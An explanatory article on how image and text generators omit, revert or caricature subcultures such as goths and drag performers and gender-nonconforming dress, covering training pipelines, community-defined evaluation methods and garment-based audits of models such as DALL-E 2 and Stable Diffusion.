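# How generative models represent small subcultures and nonconforming self-presentation

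## How image and text generators are made, and how a small group can be lost

Generative models are computer programs that produce new pictures or text after training on very large collections of existing material. An image generator takes a written request, called a prompt, and returns a picture. A language model takes text and continues or answers it. Both learn mostly from the web, where drag performers, goths, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), trans and nonbinary people, and men who wear dresses appear far less often than other people. A generator may leave them out, make them more conventional, or repeat one stereotype of them. The central question is at which stage of building a model a minority look disappears, and whether anyone can preserve it.

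A subculture is a small group with its own recognisable dress, style or customs. Examples include drag, furry fandom and goth, which grew out of British post-punk music around 1980. Nonconforming self-presentation is a broader term for dress, hair, body styling or manner that departs from what the majority expects, especially from gender norms, whether or not the person belongs to a group. A man who wears a dress to the office may not belong to any subculture, and his clothes do not establish his sexuality or gender identity. A trans woman is a woman, so it is wrong to describe her as "a man in a dress" when she wears one.

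### Default output, requested output and three failures

No prompt describes a whole picture. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, use the term "unmarked defaults" for details that go without saying. People seldom write that the figures in a scene wear clothes or where the light comes from, but the model has to fill in both. Default output is what a model produces when the prompt does not mention a trait, such as the clothes in a picture of "a person at a bus stop". Requested output is what it produces when the prompt names the trait, such as the look of "a man in a dress at a bus stop" or "a goth at a bus stop". *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) makes a similar distinction using the prompt "a doctor". If the model produces a male figure in a white coat, it has added details the user did not ask for, which is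 a different fault from misrendering a detail the user did ask for.

Omission means that a group or look is missing from the default output. For example, repeated requests for "a person at a bus stop" might never show a goth or a man in a dress. Detecting omission takes a large sample, because a rare group can be missing from a small one by chance. Suppose that one traveller in 200 is a goth and that each picture shows one traveller. A generator that matched this rate would still produce 100 pictures without a goth about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100), and it would take about 600 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

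Reversion occurs when a user asks for a nonconforming trait and the model returns the conventional one. For example, a user who types "a man in a dress at a bus stop" gets a man in a long coat, or a woman in a dress. A user who types "a goth at a bus stop" gets someone in jeans and a grey jacket. One picture is enough to show that reversion happens, but not how common it is.

In caricature, the group does appear, but nearly always with the same few stereotyped markers. A generator might show nearly every goth at a bus stop as a pale young woman with black lipstick and a corset, and nearly every man in a dress with a wig and stage make-up. Any one of these pictures could be accurate, so the fault shows only across many of them. Caricature can also affect details the prompt leaves open. "A goth at a bus stop" specifies goth dress but not age, build, skin colour or gender, so a generator can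 get the clothes right and still show the same kind of person every time.

### From web page to finished picture

In *Mage-Flow*, Microsoft's Mage Team (2026) describes nearly every stage of making one of the company's generators. The model is fairly small, with four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training data began as roughly 10 billion image-text pairs from large open datasets.

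Such datasets are usually scraped from the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues built the open dataset LAION-5B by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text (*LAION-5B*, 2022). Alt-text is a description in a page's code that replaces an image that cannot load and that screen readers can read aloud to blind visitors. The dataset uses it as the caption, but it is often a poor one. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points to extensive research showing that a large share of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for alt-text, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists mismatched text, boilerplate and spam among the common faults of scraped image-text pairs.

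Even carefully written text may leave out how a person looks. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish a description, which tells what is visible in an image, from a caption, which adds information about it. A portrait's caption may give only the sitter's name and date and place of birth. If a wedding photograph of a man in a dress is paired with the text "Alex and Sam, June 2019", the text has no words for what he is wearing.

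Filtering comes next, and much of it relies on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. After training, CLIP can give any image and any text a similarity score. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped every English pair that scored below 0.28 and every other pair below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. (LAION later replaced the collection with Re-LAION-5B, of about 5.5 billion pairs, after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse images, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) recounts.)

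CLIP also has gaps. Radford and colleagues gathered its training pairs using about 500,000 search queries. They started with words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched articles and entries from a lexical database. Slang that was in none of these groups had no query of its own.

Microsoft's filters also discard images that are small, blurred or watermarked, that a classifier marks as sexual, or that an aesthetic predictor scores low for beauty. Several thresholds rise from one training stage to the next. About 1.3 billion of the 10 billion pairs remain. Qwen3-VL, a model that describes pictures, then writes new captions for them at four levels of detail, from a short phrase to an account of lighting and style.

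Other developers keep some of the original text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps web captions that fit their images well and replaces poor ones with machine-written captions. For captions with a middling CLIP-based score (0.30 to 0.65), a captioning model uses both the image and the old text, in order to preserve names and specific details. This matters a good deal for a subculture, because "a woman in a long black coat" may be an accurate caption but does not connect the picture with the word "goth".

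Main training follows. Most open image generators are diffusion models, which, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, rest on a process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs the other way. Mage-Flow uses a simple recipe for the noise:

noisy image = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

Here t runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, pure noise. Each training step mixes an image with fresh noise at a random t. The network receives the noisy image, t and the caption, and predicts the direction that leads from the noise back to the image. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction. The calculation uses a compressed version of the image to save computing time. Because the caption is part of the input, the network gradually learns to associate words with visual features. After enough image-caption pairs, "goth" shifts the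 prediction towards black clothes and silver jewellery.

Microsoft ran this procedure on 1.2 billion pairs at low resolution, then on 600 million and 300 million cleaner pairs at higher resolutions, and finally on 150 million selected pairs. The result is a base model, one that has finished its main training on a large dataset but has not yet had preference tuning.

The final round on selected pairs is an instance of fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and produces a copy as large as the original. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a less demanding alternative that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised for language models in *LoRA*. It freezes each original table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with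 W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold about 65,500, or 1/256 as many. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file needed for each adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can keep one base model and swap small add-ons.

Preference tuning is further training that makes a model produce what human raters, or a model of them, prefer. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues wrote in *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (2023) that nobody had yet reported it for image generators, but it is now routine. People see two pictures for the same prompt and choose one. Developers use many such votes to train a reward model, which scores pictures to predict which ones people will prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the difference between two pictures' scores determines the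 odds that people will choose one over the other. If one picture scores a point higher, it should get about 73% of the votes.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. The generator being trained then makes several pictures for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update moves the generator towards the high-scoring pictures and away from the low-scoring ones. Developers can also train the generator directly on preferred and rejected pictures first and use reward models afterwards, as the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes. Some tuning objectives are mode-seeking, which means they penalize the model only slightly for dropping rare kinds of output.

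The criteria behind the score affect whether a model produces what the prompt requests. A rater may well choose a handsome picture of a man in a suit over a clumsy one of a man in a dress, even when the prompt asked for the dress. Ban and colleagues consider votes a guide to broad appeal but a weak guide to whether an image includes every requested item, so they add a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the prompt. Microsoft's team uses automated judges throughout. Of its roughly 20,000 tuning prompts, about 10,000 test how well the model renders written text, 4,000 concern beauty, and 6,000 test whether objects, attributes and numbers match the request.

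A trained generator makes a picture by starting from pure random noise and removing some of it at each step to fit the prompt. Mage-Flow takes 20 steps, and a faster version takes four. Many systems add guidance, a sampling method that makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce many different people. The generator fills in details the prompt left out during these steps. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from a generator's internal activity partway through. The language model could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint from early steps, while its answers about clothing, hair and colour improved markedly in later ones. This fits the idea that the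 generator settles clothing after it has placed the figure.

Not every image generator works by diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) introduced an autoregressive image generator inside GPT-4o. It builds a picture piece by piece, conditioning each piece on those before it, much as a language model builds a sentence.

Commercial services put filters around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks the request and can refuse it before generation begins, a monitor that checks all text and images entering the generator, and a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. If a filter wrongly flags a drag performer as sexual content, the user gets no picture. An auditor should count this separately from reversion, because the generator may be able to produce the look.

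Language models are made in similar stages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.3% of it from Common Crawl. In the main training stage, the model learns to predict the next token, which produces a base model that continues text in the style of its sources. Developers then fine-tune the base model on sample answers, train a reward model on answers that people have ranked, and tune the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. In use, the language model samples one token at a time from the probabilities it has learned, and the provider can screen both the question and the answer. The same failures occur in text as in images. In a story about a man dressing for a party, for example, omission would mean that he puts on trousers in every version.

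### Why a rare look is hard to learn

The simplest reason a small group can be lost is that it appears rarely in the training data. Barolo writes that patterns over-represented in the data become over-represented in the output, while under-represented ones stay rare. Microsoft's team found that web data had few examples of rare objects, uncommon attributes and under-represented styles. The team added pictures for such cases and made common subjects less frequent in training, but a few subjects still filled much of the collection, and a great many had few pictures each.

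The scarcity of images is made worse when captions don't name the subculture. A photograph of a goth helps a generator produce "a goth" on request only if its caption contains that word or something close to it. Without such a caption, the photograph may still help the network learn what black lace looks like, but in association with other words.

Looks also change after a model's training data ends. According to Barolo, the language model GPT-5 was released in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024, so a style that spread in between was absent from its training. Insiders may also describe a look with a word that means something else to outsiders. In drag slang, a "beat" face is flawlessly made up, but a generator that has linked the word only to its everyday sense might produce bruises. The user would get no warning. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) point out in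 *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* that these systems always return an image, even when the prompt contains unrecognized terms.

The remedy depends on the stage at which the look was lost. If filters removed nearly every picture of a man in a dress, the network can only try to combine men and dresses from separate pictures, and someone may have to collect new pictures and fine-tune the model on them. If the base model produces the look but the tuned model does not, the model had the ability before preference tuning, and a different preference objective might have kept it. Running the same prompts through the base and tuned versions distinguishes these cases, and Microsoft's model family includes both versions. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI names only broad sources of training data, such as the public web, partners, users and human trainers, and customers see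 only pictures that have passed through every stage.

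## Deciding what a faithful image is, and who decides

An auditor can compare a base model with its tuned version to find where a look disappeared, but someone must first decide which pictures count as showing that look. For example, the prompt "a goth man" might produce a picture of a man with a shaved head, no make-up and a plain black coat. One auditor might accept him as an understated goth, while another might reject the picture because nothing in it would let a goth recognize him as one. An auditor who chooses between these standards after seeing the results can make the same generator look good or bad.

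*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and three other institutions, borrows a distinction from the social sciences. Systematisation means spelling out the concept to be measured, and operationalisation means building an instrument to measure it. If researchers skip the first step, they adopt by default whatever definition the instrument implies. CLIPScore, for example, uses CLIP to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, so anyone who relies on it alone has in effect defined a faithful image of a goth as one that resembles pictures with "goth" in their web captions. The study's concept is preferred representation, the way a community wishes to be portrayed.

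### What can count as faithful

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to write prompts about their own cultures. Participants commented on the resulting pictures individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined.

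The comments fell into five groups. Incorrectness covers errors about particular things, such as a wrong shape for Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower. Missingness is the absence of something expected. One participant noted that no picture of Sri Lanka, an island, showed a beach. Specificity means getting the subgroup right, such as the regional style of a sari. Coherence is whether the parts of a scene belong together. A Pakistani participant objected to an image showing women in jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest. Connotation is what a picture suggests to viewers. Any one bearded Pakistani man is plausible, but participants felt that showing every man with a beard fed a Western stereotype.

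The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick one explains what the wink meant. A reference photograph can support a thin check, such as whether a goth's boots have the right buckles, but it can't settle whether anyone would wear those boots to a particular club, or whether the picture makes goth dress look like a Halloween costume. Participants often knew something was wrong but couldn't explain it, and said things like "there's a vibe". A written checklist would probably miss some of what they noticed.

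Accuracy can also conflict with dignity. In the Pakistani workshop, participants argued over whether pictures of their cities should include electricity poles and stray cats. They also disagreed about clothes. One participant wore crop tops herself but did not expect to see one in a picture of a bazaar. She wanted traditional dress because most women in the scene would wear it. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman in modern clothes.

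*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict among people with dwarfism, whom strangers often stare at in public. The staff member who led the project for an American organisation wanted some generated pictures to show strangers staring, because it was true to life and part of the community's history. A drag performer might similarly want pictures to include hostility on the street as well as an adoring audience.

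A picture may need a familiar marker for viewers to recognise the group it shows, but if every picture uses the same marker, the result is caricature. The lead of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments struggled to find any picture online that avoided the standard white man with sunglasses, cane and guide dog. Yet if a picture shows no cane or other sign, viewers may not realise that the person is blind. Many nonbinary people, and drag performers out of drag, are similarly hard to recognise as such in a picture.

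### Who may decide

A developer who collects ratings has to decide what weight to give them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's outputs. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge, and the designers may overrule them. In the evidence role, raters provide information about facts, including what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters' decisions count because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

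The cheapest approach is to ask many individuals and combine their answers. This can show how opinions vary, as when a survey of non-cisgender people records how many object to a picture, and no single spokesperson controls the outcome. But who is asked matters a good deal. A random panel of 100 people, like a sample of 100 pictures, may well contain no goths. Thieme and colleagues cite an earlier finding that raters from outside a region tended to favour exaggerated, stereotyped pictures of it.

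Recruiting only insiders avoids that problem, but researchers must still decide how to combine the votes. If 60 of 100 trans raters accept a picture and 40 find it demeaning, a majority verdict records a pass and omits the 40 objections. Coyne recommends keeping the percentages when the aim is to learn what a community thinks. Low agreement between raters is also not a reason to discard their answers, since the disagreement may be real.

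Deliberation lets members hear each other's reasons before they judge. In the Pakistani workshop, people from different regions discovered that they celebrated the holiday of Nauroz in quite different ways, which they would not have learned from separate questionnaires. Kiden, Peter and colleagues argue in *Back to the Communities* (2025) that members of a culture are the best judges of its portrayal, and their method allows for uncertainty, disagreement and feelings. For *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (2024), Mack and colleagues held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that generators repeatedly reduced each disability to a stock figure. But workshops are slow and, as Qadri and colleagues concede, hard to scale. They may also end without a verdict, and confident speakers can dominate them.

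A designated representative can apply a consistent standard to thousands of pictures and explain it to developers. The representative may also know which members others tend to overlook. But one person's taste may be mistaken for the community's. Coyne considers it implausible that a lone rater has authority merely by being a rater. In his account, raters gain authority by forming a random or representative group, and the designers must agree to be bound by their decisions.

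Outside experts can help find technical faults and spare members from looking at insulting pictures, but they tend to bring their own categories. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often measure diversity by skin tone, which in many cultures is not an important difference between groups. Their participants also feared that outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, and one admitted that he would do the same if asked to judge pictures of Africa.

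Coyne advises developers to split rating into separate questions and pick the right judges for each. An expert could check hands and buckles, for example, while goths decide whether the picture is respectful. He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents decisions as the community's while keeping control of them. A simple test for this is whether the community could overrule the company on a disputed picture.

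### Community Libraries and Community Scorers

The most developed attempt to base a measurement on a community's wishes uses designated representatives. Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with three non-profit organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. The researchers paid the organisations, and each organisation's project lead spent three days a week on the work.

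The leads started with photographs because abstract questions about values had produced vague answers in early trials. Each chose about ten that represented the community well and explained why. Next, they laid out an imaginary magazine with a cover and five feature pages, which made them decide which themes mattered most. They then consulted members and built a Community Library, a collection of 400 photographs arranged by theme. For each photograph, the lead wrote why it was a good representation and drew labelled boxes around up to five important people or objects. GPT-4o, a language model, turned each photograph and its explanation into a prompt.

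The process changed some of the leads' minds. At a workshop in Nairobi, members with vision impairments worried that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes, but also that leaving them out would silence rural members. The lead proposed consulting rural people. On his visits he was surprised to meet many blind farmers, and he added farming as a theme. The American lead had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on stage. She recropped it to include the audience, who were also members of the community, so that it showed shared enjoyment rather than people on display for outsiders.

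Consultation varied widely. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature heard from 57 of its more than 600 members. The American one, which has over 7,500 members, met with five board members and then with 18 board members and committee chairs. Its LGBTQ sub-community did not take part. A library can therefore have an organisation's backing and still overlook a minority within the group.

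*Measuring Preferred Representation* then used the libraries to build Community Scorers, models that predict how a community would rate a generated picture. For each community, the researchers ran 100 prompts from the library through three generators (Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo) to get 300 pictures. The lead rated each picture from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers had first asked leads which of two pictures was better, the usual format for preference tuning, but leads found it hard to say whether a picture that made an adult look like a child was worse than one that erased the disability.

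The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that takes in both images and text, on 70% of the ratings. They used the remaining 30% to select the best version. Training took under three and a half hours on one graphics processor. For the final test, they wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures.

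Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It considers every pair of pictures:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.50 means that the scorer and the lead agree on the order of 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0.22 means 61%.

| Metric | What it rates | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
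|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between picture and prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | General appeal to people | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | Match, as judged by a multimodal language model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ2 | Consistency of answers to questions about the picture | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | Cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | The community's view, from instructions alone | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
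| Community Scorer | The community lead's rating | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

HPSv2 does poorly because it was trained on a large number of choices between pictures, so it estimates what people in general find attractive. The Kenyan lead for people of short stature marked down a classroom picture because the person looked like a child in uniform and the stepping stool was a kind that is easy to fall from. General raters have little reason to notice the stool. A score of 0.02 means that HPSv2's ranking had almost no relation to hers, which is a warning for anyone who tunes a generator towards general preference.

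The Community Scorer performed best for all three communities, and its lead over the untuned Phi-4 was statistically significant for each. Its lead over LLaVAScore, the strongest ready-made metric, was not significant for any of them after correcting for three comparisons. The differences were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03 against a corrected threshold of about 0.017. With so few test pictures, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of this size. The ratings are also somewhat noisy. When one lead rated some pictures again six months later, agreement with the first round was 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. That community's scorer reached 0.24 on the same measure.

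The result was clearer when the researchers used the scorers as filters, keeping only the test pictures that a scorer rated 4 or higher. Phi-4 without fine-tuning let through 95–100% of the pictures that the leads had rated bad (1 or 2). The Community Scorers let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones (4 or 5). The reduction in bad pictures was significant for every community. Losing up to 31% of good pictures may be tolerable when a service can generate more, but it would harm a training set that has few pictures of the group.

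All of these results measure agreement with one person per community. The same lead supplied both the training and test ratings, so a high tau does not show that other members would agree. The study describes this as Coyne's authority model, on the grounds that the leads had spent months building consensus. A single lead is a weaker authority than the representative group Coyne has in mind, and the case for relying on one depends on how good the consultation was. An easy check would be to show some of the pictures to members who had no part in building the library and compare their ratings with the lead's.

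The researchers also removed most of the worst pictures before the leads saw them, including those that erased the disability or gave a person with dwarfism pointed ears. They did this to protect the leads, but as a result nobody has validated the scorers on the equivalent of outright reversion or crude caricature. The scorers also don't measure variety. They judge one picture at a time, so a generator that drew the same dignified goth 100 times could get full marks.

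### When a group has no organisation

The method relies on disability organisations having defined memberships and established ways of talking and settling disputes, which is why Thieme and colleagues chose them. Goths have no membership list, and men who wear dresses may not regard themselves as a group at all. If they don't, a representative has no collective preference to report.

The method would carry over only if people inside the subculture accepted someone's right to speak for it, at least on this question. The organisers of a furry convention might be able to reach thousands of furries, but nobody appointed them to decide how furries should look in generated pictures. The representative would need money and time to consult people outside the most visible circle, such as older goths or drag kings (performers who usually play men). Members would also have to agree enough for a single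 rating to be meaningful. If drag performers split between those who want glamour and those who want a deliberately ugly look, an average of the two might suit neither group, and two libraries would be better than one. Some people may not want these systems to depict them at all.

Photographs also raise problems of consent and privacy. The Kenyan lead for people with vision impairments and his members agreed to leave out pictures that showed strangers and to ask relatives and friends for consent. The American lead avoided the need for parental consent by asking adults for pictures from their own childhoods. But a trans adult might not want to share a childhood picture, and a man who wears dresses only at home could lose his privacy if his picture entered a public dataset.

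Someone must also control the collection afterwards. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, helped the same three organisations write licences for their libraries. Each organisation started from a standard Creative Commons licence and could add clauses on permitted uses, banned uses and respectful portrayal. Misuse is a real risk, since people have already used image generators to create fake influencers with Down syndrome to sell sexual content. Even these organisations worried about how to monitor and enforce their terms. For a group without an organisation, it's unclear who would notice a breach or have standing to complain.

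If these conditions aren't met, a researcher can still recruit a varied set of insiders, as Qadri and colleagues did through local partners, and report their disagreements. The researcher would then have evidence about what some members think, without claiming to represent the whole group.

### Audits led by community members

Community members can also look for harms without first agreeing on an ideal picture. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop that the organisation Queer in AI held at a research conference in 2025. The 16 participants were queer people working in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy. None had formal training in auditing.

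They split into four groups, each with one scenario: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells personalised advertising, a system that removes "sexually explicit" pictures from social media, and the work of labelling hateful content to train such systems. Each group spent 30 minutes filling in a worksheet that combined stages of development, from defining the problem to evaluation, with four types of harm. Content harms come from what a system produces or removes, and conduct harms come from the behaviour it encourages. Contact harms come from the connections it makes or breaks between people, and contract harms come from the terms on which people use it or work for it. The groups then compared their findings.

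All four traced harms to how the problem was defined and how data was collected, before any model was trained. In the moderation case, participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. They argued that a classifier built on such norms would remove pictures of drag performers and trans people regardless of context, and that creators would learn to censor themselves. The group studying data labelling added that labellers who don't know drag may mark a performance as harmful when their only choices are "harmful" and "not harmful". A test that only counts a finished classifier's errors against its official labels would miss these problems, because the labels are in dispute.

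The workshop cannot show that community audits find more than technical audits do. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no conventional audit of the same systems for comparison, and that the shared worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers. The participants also had technical backgrounds, which most queer people do not. The groups discussed types of system without testing any products, and none of the four scenarios involved an image generator.

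For *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), Bennett, Kane and Harrington recruited 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs, who wrote and edited their own prompts on topics they chose. In most evaluations, researchers write the prompts and community members only react to the pictures. In an audit of drag, a researcher might type "a drag queen on stage", while a performer might ask for a queen on the night bus home with make-up half removed.

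## Testing whether a model can show dress that breaks gender norms

When people write their own prompts, an auditor learns what they want from a generator. But it is hard to compare two generators that received different requests. A controlled audit gives every generator the same prompts and counts something simple, such as whether a requested dress appears. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, developed a version that works in five steps:

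1. Choose group words ("a man", "a woman"), traits ("in a dress", "in a tie") and contexts ("sitting at a table", "riding a bike").
2. Write neutral prompts, which leave the trait out ("a man sitting at a table"), and explicit prompts, which name it ("a man in a dress sitting at a table"). Neutral prompts test default output and explicit prompts test requested output.
3. Decide how many images to make for each prompt before making any, and keep them all.
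4. Ask people to mark whether the trait is visible in each image.
5. Calculate how often each trait appears for each group word, and compare the frequencies.

The choices in the first step affect the result. An auditor's sense of which traits seem masculine or feminine may be unusual, so it helps to ask others. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), 320 people in the United States rated how strongly various descriptions suggested a gender. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that a bare prompt such as "a photo of a mover" does not reliably predict how a generator will draw the same subject in a scene. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a comparison of four generations of Stable Diffusion, reports that the mix of men and women also changed substantially with phrasing, and more so in later generations.

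### Why count garments instead of genders

Many audits ask for "a photo of a CEO" and use software to sort the people in the pictures into men and women. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, "the person looks like a male or a female?" They used only these two categories, although they acknowledged that even humans can't reliably judge a wide range of genders from appearance. BLIP-2 was right for 82% of labelled test photographs.

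Zhang and colleagues consider this approach fundamentally inappropriate. Appearance does not determine a person's gender, and existing classifiers perform poorly for transgender people. For nonconforming dress, the method can also be circular. A classifier trained on photographs in which nearly everyone in a dress is a woman may treat a dress as evidence that the wearer is a woman. If a generator then correctly draws a man in a dress, the classifier may label him a woman, and the test will not count the image as a success.

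Human sorting has a similar weakness. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers sorted generated people into male, female and unknown. When a figure mixed masculine and feminine features, they thought a generation error more likely than an attempt at diversity. An accurate picture of an androgynous person could easily be mistaken for an error.

If the prompt names the group, as in "a man in a dress", the auditor doesn't have to guess it from the picture. But Zhang and colleagues asked "Do you see a person in a dress?", so a generator that responded to that prompt with a woman in a dress would pass. They acknowledge that a model may draw the garment correctly and the person incorrectly. One possible check is to shuffle the pictures from "a man in a dress" and "a woman in a dress", hide the prompts, and ask raters which prompt produced each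 picture. If they do no better than chance, the word "man" probably had little visible effect. Raters will use stereotypes to decide, so this result would be a reason to look more closely at the pictures, but it would not establish the gender of anyone in them.

### The Gender Presentation Differences study

Zhang and colleagues chose 15 common, visible items: boots, slippers, jeans, shorts, slacks, dress, skirt, suit, shirt, uniform, jacket, hat, tie, mask and gloves. They took 16 contexts from captions of everyday photographs and used two group words, "a woman" and "a man". Combining these gave 32 neutral prompts and 480 explicit ones. With five images per prompt, each model produced 160 neutral and 2,400 explicit images, or 80 for each combination of group word and garment.

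The models were CogView2, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, all from 2022. Three paid annotators judged each image, and the majority decided. They looked for all 15 items in images from neutral prompts, but only for the requested item in images from explicit prompts. A garment counted only if someone was wearing it, so dresses on a rack beside a woman did not count. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

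The study's score is the mean absolute difference in frequency over the garments:

score = (1/15) × sum over the 15 garments of |frequency for "a woman" − frequency for "a man"|

A score of 0 means every garment appeared equally often for both group words. The absolute value prevents a garment that appears more often on women from cancelling one that appears more often on men. The table gives both scores for each model and how often a requested dress or skirt appeared.

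| Model | Neutral score | Explicit score | Woman in a dress | Man in a dress | Woman in a skirt | Man in a skirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The dress produced the largest gap between men and women in all three models. Out of 80 requests for a man in a dress, annotators saw a dress about once for CogView2, nine times for DALL-E 2 and 22 times for Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 almost always put a woman in a dress when asked and usually put a man in a skirt, so its failure was specific to the combination of "man" and "dress". Stable Diffusion had a gap in the other direction for ties, which it drew less often for women than for men (a difference of 0.35), even when the prompt asked for one.

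With neutral prompts, women wore dresses in 14% of images from CogView2, 4% from DALL-E 2 and 9% from Stable Diffusion. No man wore one in any model's images.

The overall score can be misleading because it combines results for 15 garments. DALL-E 2 had the best explicit score but the worst gap for dresses, at 0.88. The dress accounts for about half of its score, and the average gap for the other 14 garments is only 0.06. How often a generator shows a man in a dress is therefore a more direct measure of whether it can do so than the overall score.

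A weak model can also score well. CogView2 had the lowest neutral score, but annotators found each garment in only about 6% of its images on average, and those images matched their prompts less well than the other models' did. A generator that drew unrecognisable clothes for everyone would score a perfect 0. CogView2's score of 0.02 is also no evidence of a difference between the group words, because two samples of 80 would differ by about 0.03 on average by chance even if a garment's true frequency were 6% for both.

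### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the garment test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures above describe only older models, and how often a current generator puts a man in a dress on request remains unknown. Newer tests examine the same kind of failure with other traits.

The closest test of this is *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which has 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene with a neutral prompt that leaves a trait unstated, one that asks for the stereotypical trait, and one that asks for its opposite. Dai and colleagues made three images per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open generator from 2025, and had a vision-language model judge which trait appeared. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. It reverted to the stereotype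 in 31% of the images for opposite requests. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time. Stable Diffusion 3 had a wider gap, 96% against 38%, in scenes where its own default was strongest.

The researchers chose scenes in which Qwen-Image already tended to produce the stereotype, so these rates apply to hard cases rather than typical prompts. A man in a dress is plausibly a hard case, since the 2022 models never produced one by default.

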